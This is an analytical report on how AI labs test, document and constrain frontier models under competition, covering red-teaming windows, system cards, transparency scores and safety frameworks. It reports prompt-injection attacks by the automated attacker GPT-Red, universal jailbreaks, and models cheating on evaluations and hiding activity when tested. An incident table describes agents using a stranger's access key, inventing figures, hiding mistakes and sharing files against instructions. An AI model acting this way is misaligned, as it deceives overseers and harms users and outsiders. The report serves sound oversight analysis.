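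The figure for GPT-4o comes from OpenAI employees who spoke to the Washington Post in July 2024. They said the company had rushed its new tests for catastrophic risk to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. It reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red-teamers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for several months. Both accounts can be true if outsiders had months with early versions and staff had a week for the final tests.

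METR's figures are the most reliable in the table because they come from a named tester and consistently measure how long before release its access began. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release. In April it complained of a "relatively short time" with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. So one important outside tester got more time during 2025, even though OpenAI's lead over its rivals had not grown.

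In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some other outside testers said that by July 2026 they had far less time than before to study models ahead of release. Axios did not name the testers or the labs, and it quoted no company in reply. It also found that testers often share one connection to the model, which has a usage cap. A tester with ten days of access may therefore manage only a few days of work.

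Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short testing windows and limited access because testing is voluntary for developers, and evaluators "have to stay on their good side". For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

Every row except the last concerns OpenAI, so the series gives some support to the claim that the company hurried particular tests in 2024 and 2025, but no evidence about whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind did the same.

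### More subjects and new kinds of tester

Some testing windows shrank, but the tests covered more. In October 2023, OpenAI planned to track risks including cyberattacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. Its system card for GPT-5.6 has long sections on biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Newer sections cover whether the model would undermine its own safeguards and whether it would deliberately do badly in a test (sandbagging). Persuasion, however, became a lower priority. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

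The number of outside red-teamers hardly changed at first. VentureBeat puts it at over 100 for GPT-4, much the same as OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o. The bigger change was in who tested the models. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI lists evaluations by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, as well as a programme that rewards people for finding gaps in its biology safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it lists evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a version without guardrails and recorded its highest scores yet on several expert-level biology tests. On one test of advanced bioengineering, the model scored 68.3 per cent, compared with 59.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Specialists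 can detect a change like that because they repeat the test on each new model, whereas a new group of individual red-teamers would struggle to do so.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment in mid-2026 for its broader set of tests and its varied work with outsiders, but gave it only a C+, the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The reviewers considered six indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments on how much a model helps people do harm, and access for outsiders before release. None of the six directly measures how long testing lasts, so a company could lead on breadth while giving some testers only a few days.

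### GPT-Red

OpenAI's clearest case for faster testing is GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. Its main method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent obeys them instead of its user. OpenAI acknowledged that earlier automated attackers tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that failed. GPT-Red learned by playing against a group of defending models. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

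OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) compares the automated red-teamer GPT-Red with human red-teamers in a copy of an existing contest, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red found a working attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the humans. It also took control of a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

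OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections worked on the finished model, and on OpenAI's hardest direct prompt injection test it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. These are real improvements, but the first figure overstates the model's resistance because it had trained against the same attacker. Human testers still found another kind of weakness. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, "within hours" of starting on the model's hacking safeguards, AISI discovered universal jailbreaks, which are methods for getting round the safeguards across a whole range of requests. OpenAI says it fixed them before the public release.

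GPT-Red used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the later stage in which a lab shapes a model's behaviour. This was a substantial investment in safety by a company under pressure from close rivals. But the market rewards this kind of safety, because a business will not give an agent access to its files if any email can hijack the agent. The investment is therefore stronger evidence for a race to the top on harms to customers than against a race to the bottom on harms to outsiders.

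### What a day of testing is worth

OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's safeguards, and called its safeguard testing more intensive than for any earlier release. Spread over 10,000 chips, that search would take about three days. Three days on ten chips would provide only a thousandth as much chip time, so the length of a testing period doesn't measure how much testing was done. The Financial Times' sources and OpenAI could therefore both have been right in 2025, if testing time fell while the work done per day rose.

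More capable models, however, are harder to test because they outgrow existing tests. When every model scores near the top, the scores no longer show which one is dangerous. Spending days on an old test is then of little use unless someone also pays for a harder one. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular hacking test, built on serious software flaws that nobody had yet published. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

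Even a thorough test can examine the wrong version. AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not then verify the final configuration. The public therefore had only the word of OpenAI and its own outside testers that the fix worked. Another day of access at the end might have been more useful than another week at the beginning. OpenAI maintains that the checkpoints it tests are nearly identical to the models it releases. That may be true of a model's knowledge, but a safeguard test needs to cover late changes to filters.

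### Models that notice or cheat

Longer access does not help much if the model cheats on the test. METR measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for shortcuts to the right answer, such as hidden test cases, more often than any other public model METR had tried in the same setting. Counting those attempts as failures gave a result of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out removed some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR regarded none of the numbers as a robust measurement, even though it had better access to this model than to GPT-4.5.

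Models are also learning to recognise when they are being tested. The trade journalist Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that three outside testers, AISI, METR and Apollo Research, saw signs that GPT-5.6 thinks about being evaluated and hides some of what it does. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might behave differently with a customer. A model can also behave worse in a test than it would in use, as Google DeepMind found with Gemini.

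One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. OpenAI does this by replaying past conversations with a new model before release. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation*, by the blogger ngloverr, reports that OpenAI used 1.3 million conversations in work published in June 2026 and found that the models showed almost no sign of recognizing the test. The method is better at finding common faults than rare ones, since few of those conversations are likely to involve a serious attempt to build a weapon.

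OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, and argues for pairing tests with a limited, monitored release that it can reverse. On that view, a shorter test followed by a slow release might be as safe as a long test followed by a sudden one. A slow release would not help with dangers that arise before it begins. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or in the company's own tests. He made this argument just after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test. If he is right, the number of days before public release is the wrong period to measure, because the danger can begin during training.

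### Delays ordered by the government

In mid-2026 the US government affected the timetable more visibly than any company policy did. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the period was cut from 90 days, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers.

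Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while trusted organisations used Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Three days later the government barred foreigners from both. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it cut off access for everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the reported cause was a jailbreak found by Amazon that let Fable 5 search for software flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models. It then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Some trusted American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

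OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June, says the company was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The public got the model 13 days later, on 9 July. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers.

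The two delays weaken one argument for hurrying. A lab that waits alone may lose customers to its rival, but two leading labs held back within the same month lose fewer to each other. Delaying both resembles the common rule in Gan's model, though the coverage was far from complete. According to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the vetting would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software, so some competitors could continue as before. Neither delay shows that a lab had become more cautious, since both companies objected to the way the government had acted.

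The White House completed its testing framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies don't have to publish the results or even disclose that they took part. Altman nevertheless volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI wrote that its own new safety requirements were also slowing its releases. When a lab now takes longer to release a model, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it chose to wait or the government asked it to.

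## System cards and other safety documentation

While governments keep their test results confidential, the public learns what a lab found mainly from the lab's own documents, the most important of which is the system card. Anthropic publishes one with each new model family, covering benchmark scores, known limitations and risks, safety test and red-teaming results, and how it trained the model. A card is partly a safety report and partly an advertisement, since good benchmark scores help sell the model.

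This documentation can be measured in three ways, from easiest to hardest: whether a system card exists, how long after release it appears, and how much an outsider can check. Timing matters because people who adopt a model before its card appears cannot take the card into account. To check a company's report that its model passed a test for help with biological weapons, a reader needs to know which test the company used, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and what score would have counted as a failure. Repeating the test would also require the questions and the code, which a company may have good reason to keep secret when the subject is weapons.

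### The lapses of 2025

In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and five other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models. xAI signed similar but looser commitments at a summit in Seoul the next year. Four releases in 2025 fell short of what outsiders had come to expect.

| Model | Release | Card | Delay | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | It had tested the product before launch |
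| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

OpenAI first offered Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, only to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the system card on the day it opened the product to cheaper plans. The initial restriction limited how many people used Deep Research before the card was available, but those subscribers were still members of the public.

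Google's lapse has the clearest link to competition. Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry, and that a card would follow when Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available. The card came two months before general availability, but millions of people could already use the "experimental" model. The card was only six pages long, and outside experts complained that it contained too little information to judge the model's risks.

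OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model has some merit. The model was less capable than o3, which came out two days later with a full system card, and OpenAI posted some safety results for GPT-4.1 a month after release. But OpenAI decided for itself what counted as a frontier model. A company that can call a release experimental, or not frontier, can document fewer important models without breaking its promise to document them all.

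xAI's delay in publishing a system card for Grok 4 was the longest and the hardest to excuse, because the company presented the model as the most intelligent in the world. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI within days of the release. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results until August. The rivals' reaction is weak evidence for a race to the top, because their researchers condemned the missing card and the companies did not stop publishing their own.

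These four cases show that the practice was fragile, but they cannot show a trend, since they attracted attention because they were lapses. OpenAI published system cards on launch day for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 in the same year.

### Cards and risk reports since then

In November 2025, Google and xAI both published cards on launch day for their next major models, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.6 during the partners-only preview in June 2026, so the public could read it before using the model. It is less clear how consistently Google and xAI documented their releases in 2026.

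The most detailed system cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 (March 2024) had about 40 pages, and its card for Claude 4 (May 2025) had about 120. Length is a crude measure, since a company can fill pages with benchmark scores, but much of the added material covered how the model behaves when it has a chance to deceive or sabotage.

Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which assess together what a model can do, who might misuse it and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic says the reports explain why it continues to develop and deploy its models, and that independent outsiders review the reports. System cards seldom include this reasoning. For example, a system card might give a model's score on a biology test as 68 per cent without stating whether the company considers that acceptable.

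System cards, and most of the promises companies make about them, apply to released models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab could therefore publish a perfect card for every product without informing the public about the most dangerous model it was running.

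### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running measure of what AI companies disclose comes from researchers at Stanford and other American universities. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use.

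| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | 58 | BigCode, 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of the index. It was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results and advised caution in comparing results from different years.

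That advice is sound, because three things changed at once between 2024 and 2025. First, the researchers made several indicators stricter and added subjects such as synthetic data and whistleblower protection. For example, a company no longer earned a point for saying that its model could generate text, and had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

The companies assessed also changed. Low scorers such as xAI, Alibaba and Midjourney joined, and BigCode, the open research project that scored highest in 2024, dropped out. The headline average fell 17 points, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell only about 6, from about 55 to 49. Seven of those nine scored lower, while IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

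Finally, the source of the information changed. In 2024 every company filled in a report for the researchers, revealing new facts on an average of 16.6 indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent. The researchers used public material to write reports for the other six companies they scored, including Anthropic. Those six scored about half as much on average as the companies that wrote their own. Part of the gap arises because some facts, such as a company's organisation chart, are available only if the company volunteers them, and part is probably because the six companies are more secretive. The refusals are evidence of declining openness, though one company said only that its team was too busy.

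The next table gives the frontier labs' scores in the index. The last two columns show the share of points each lab earned in 2025 for disclosing risks and for disclosing the safeguards it trained into the model. Each of these two areas has only five indicators, so one point is worth 20 per cent.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Risks, 2025 | Safeguards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 60% | 80% |
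| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 20% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | | | 32 | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | | | 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | | 55 | 18 | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | | | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The four labs with scores for all three years averaged 45, 52 and then 38. Meta and OpenAI, the most open of the four in 2023, became the least open. This looks like a decline among the companies that compete hardest, but the overall score is a poor measure of safety documentation. OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources, yet tied with Anthropic on risks and safeguards. Two companies scored well above the rest on risks and safeguards, but those scores can't be compared across years because the researchers rewrote the indicators in both areas.

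Nine indicators stayed the same, so they allow the fairest comparison. Wan and colleagues give examples of companies that disclosed less on them, but no total.

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its computing provider, Microsoft | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | The size of its training data | Nothing |
| Meta | The type and number of chips | The type of chip only |
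| Mistral | The model's weights | No weights, because its main model was now closed |

None of these four facts would help much in judging whether a model is dangerous, but companies also cut back on information more relevant to safety. Meta listed the kinds of content that Llama 2 should refuse, but it published no such list, and no technical report, for Llama 4. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 explained how the company detected and banned abusive users, but its card for o3 contained much less on the subject.

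Competition probably explains a good part of the secrecy about data and chips. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google gave a similar reason for not publishing the computing power it used, and added that the details could help attackers. But companies also face copyright lawsuits over their training data, which would give even a company with no rivals a reason not to disclose it.

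Competition is a weaker explanation for secrecy about tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of risk tests at release. Only IBM released enough code and detail for others to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for its safeguards. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores attract customers, while published risks could be used against a company in court. That incentive would exist even in a slow market. The pattern continued the following year, when Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks, but results on safety, fairness and similar subjects remain sparse.

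Some results support the idea that customers reward openness. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and wants to know about them. The big American labs clustered in the middle of the ranking, and the researchers think this is because they want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to reach the top. This resembles Magnuson's race to the middle more than a race to the top or the bottom.

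### Reporting incidents

System cards also leave out most of what a model does after its release. In September 2026 OpenAI called for standards for sharing misalignment incidents and "not just misalignment properties of our models", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with the model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

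A report by outside researchers pushed OpenAI to publish its scheme for disclosing misalignment. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published the scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six other incidents.

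Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case of unexpected model behaviour, and senior safety and technical staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a little investigation within 12, but set no deadline for complex ones. The most serious incidents are likely to be complex, especially if they involve another company's systems, so the deadlines may not apply where the public most needs them.

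The six reports make it possible to measure how slow disclosure had been. The table uses the discovery dates in Financial Express.

| What the model or agents did | Discovered | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted unrelated instructions into summaries of its own work | 9 August | 38 |
| Wrote summaries that hid mistakes from the user | 9 July | 69 |
| Used a stranger's exposed access key, then invented the figures it could not find | 25 May | 114 |
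| Uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | 25 May | 114 |
| Exchanged messages through an internal software store | 25 May | 114 |
| Shared files on public websites despite an instruction to use local files | 16 April | 153 |

OpenAI could also be slow to discover incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the case of the file uploaded as a source to October 2025, so OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to disclose it. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late, according to the same article.

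ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and that it had often saved incidents for a collective report or the next system card. OpenAI will now publish before it has fully fixed a problem, but it warned that the six cases do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Outsiders cannot tell whether a run of reports means worse models or a more candid company unless they know that rate, or at least how many cases OpenAI decides not to publish.

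The scheme still counts against a simple race to the bottom. OpenAI volunteered embarrassing information while competition was close, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Altman had just criticised companies for saying "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible". But the scheme followed the attack on Hugging Face, the exposure of the wiki posts and calls for new laws, so it is at least as much evidence of how a company responds to scandal as of how it responds to competition.

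### What became law, and when

Laws now require some of this documentation, which used to be voluntary. The main laws took effect at different times and differ in how much the public gets to see.

| Law | Main dates | What a developer must publish | What it must report to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; penalties from 2 August 2026 | A summary of its training data | Technical documentation; serious incidents involving the most powerful models |
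| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report by the day it releases a new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

California's law matters most for system cards. The largest developers must publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and says how far outside evaluators took part. If the law had applied to Grok 4 in July 2025, the 42-day delay in publishing its card would probably have broken it. Companies choose their own tests and how much detail to give, so the law can more easily ensure that a card is published on time than that it is informative. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in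 revenue, though few would want the publicity.

European law does less to make companies publish safety documents. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. By the end of that year, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed it in full and xAI in part, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. The signatories, including xAI, scored 11 points higher than the others in the 2025 transparency index, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too new to have caused this. They expect the duty to summarise training data to raise scores from 2026. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, helped write the code.

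The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to regulators, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki don't fit neatly into any of the categories. OpenAI's scheme therefore covers behaviour that causes no measurable harm, which European law largely leaves out.

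These dates limit what later improvements can prove. The lapses at Google, OpenAI and xAI all came before the first legal duties took effect, and the cards published on time in November 2025 came after California passed its law but before it took effect. Since January 2026, a card on launch day may mean only that a company is obeying the law. Voluntary and required commitments are unusually easy to tell apart at Anthropic, which in December 2025 published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document that can go further. Because Anthropic can weaken the voluntary policy at any time, changes to it are better evidence of competitive pressure than anything California requires the company to publish.

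## Safety frameworks and the pledges to pause

Anthropic's voluntary policy is a safety framework, and its main American rivals publish their own. Each framework starts with thresholds. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, defines a threshold as a predefined level of risk at which a company has to take extra precautions.

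Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the steps in detail. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it would give people with modest resources enough help to cause severe additional harm with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model against this threshold before its first external release. It sets an alert slightly below the threshold because a later version of the model might cross the threshold before the next full assessment. A model that has crossed the threshold needs protection against theft and safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, monitoring and checks on who is using it. An internal body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

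Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates the model "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta added safeguards and, using its own assessment and a threshold it had chosen, judged that they had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It released the model in July 2026.

A pause pledge is a company's promise to stop training or releasing models until the necessary safeguards are ready. Stopping training sets a company back more than delaying a release, because it also falls behind on its next model. If competition erodes safety frameworks, the pause pledge is therefore likely to be among the first parts companies drop.

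### How frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Meta published its first in February 2025, and METR later counted twelve developers with frameworks.

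The first three companies to adopt frameworks did so within eight months and before any law required it, which is among the clearest cases of companies copying a higher standard. Politics explains more of what followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the major American AI companies promised governments to maintain and follow frameworks. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full frameworks.

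Copying the frameworks also demanded little of companies at first, because a promise to stop at a dangerous capability hardly constrains them while their models are far from having it. The early spread is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do when a threshold came close. But it did have a lasting effect on regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

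### What the companies rewrote

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if, for example, another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not increase. That condition formally limits the clause, but OpenAI decides whether it has been met. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risk.

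Anthropic and Meta made the most visible changes in 2026.

| Subject | Earlier text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | Delay in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Anthropic: safeguards for future models | Lists of required controls | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| Meta: critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
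| Meta: high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised the new one four times by 8 July. It had also loosened parts of the old policy for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. Anthropic said the shorter interval produced rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its current level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards and much less from employees stealing the model.

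The labels in Meta's new framework sound much weaker than its rules. Meta (2025) promised not to develop a critical-risk model further until it had identified adequate safeguards. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, is stricter because it requires Meta to define, implement and validate those safeguards before continuing. But the old framework limited access to such a model to a small number of experts, and the new one requires only "heightened access controls".

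Meta also removed something close to an implicit competitor clause. In 2025 it counted a catastrophe only if nobody could already cause it "with existing tools and resources". A rival's model could arguably have been one of those tools, and Meta's own model would then have added nothing new. The 2026 text instead uses a world without general-purpose AI as the baseline, so a careless rival no longer weakens Meta's standard in this way.

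When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider whether other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less danger. Missing safeguards against misuse can stop a public release, but only inadequate protection against theft can stop further training. Google DeepMind may call that protection adequate if it matches what others give similar models.

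The companies did not always move in the same direction. OpenAI gave manipulation a lower priority in 2025, while Google DeepMind now has a threshold for it, which the company calls exploratory.

### The reviewers' finding

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own, some citing competitors. Its reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

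The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. The texts plainly support the finding about Anthropic, but their support for the finding about Meta depends on whether one reads the labels or the conditions. In their recommendations, the reviewers asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing, but did not ask this of OpenAI or Meta.

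One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further and said the companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is too strong for Google DeepMind and Meta, which still forbid a release until they themselves judge the risk acceptable. The greater danger under their rules is that a company under pressure will judge its own model too leniently.

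### Why the companies say they changed

Anthropic gives the fullest defence. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

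This argument depends on rivals being both close behind and less careful. They are close behind, but not all of them are less careful. Gan's model suggests that one lab slowing down alone can still reduce the risk. But it treats all labs as equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that careless labs would end up in front.

Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of what rivals might do. It still supported the demanding requirements, but it moved them into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to meeting them alone. Brandeis described the American states as behaving the same way. Of all the changes in safety practice since 2023, this one fits the definition of a race to the bottom most closely, although rivals had not yet forced Anthropic to choose whether to keep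 its promise.

The companies also argue that the old thresholds were unworkable. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, according to Gallagher.

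Karnofsky reasonably argues that if crossing a threshold would halt the business, the staff who run the tests have a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Removing the penalty might make their reports more honest. But the difficulty of measuring a threshold is a reason to change the measurement, and Anthropic could have treated doubtful cases as crossings. It did roughly that for reporting when it promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Pausing in doubtful cases would have been far more expensive, largely because of competition.

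### What a conditional pledge still requires

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincides with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. In July 2026 it specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors kept overall progress steady. For a less capable model that could help make biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, but makes no specific promise to delay if they fail.

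| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed those safeguards, with a delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
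| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

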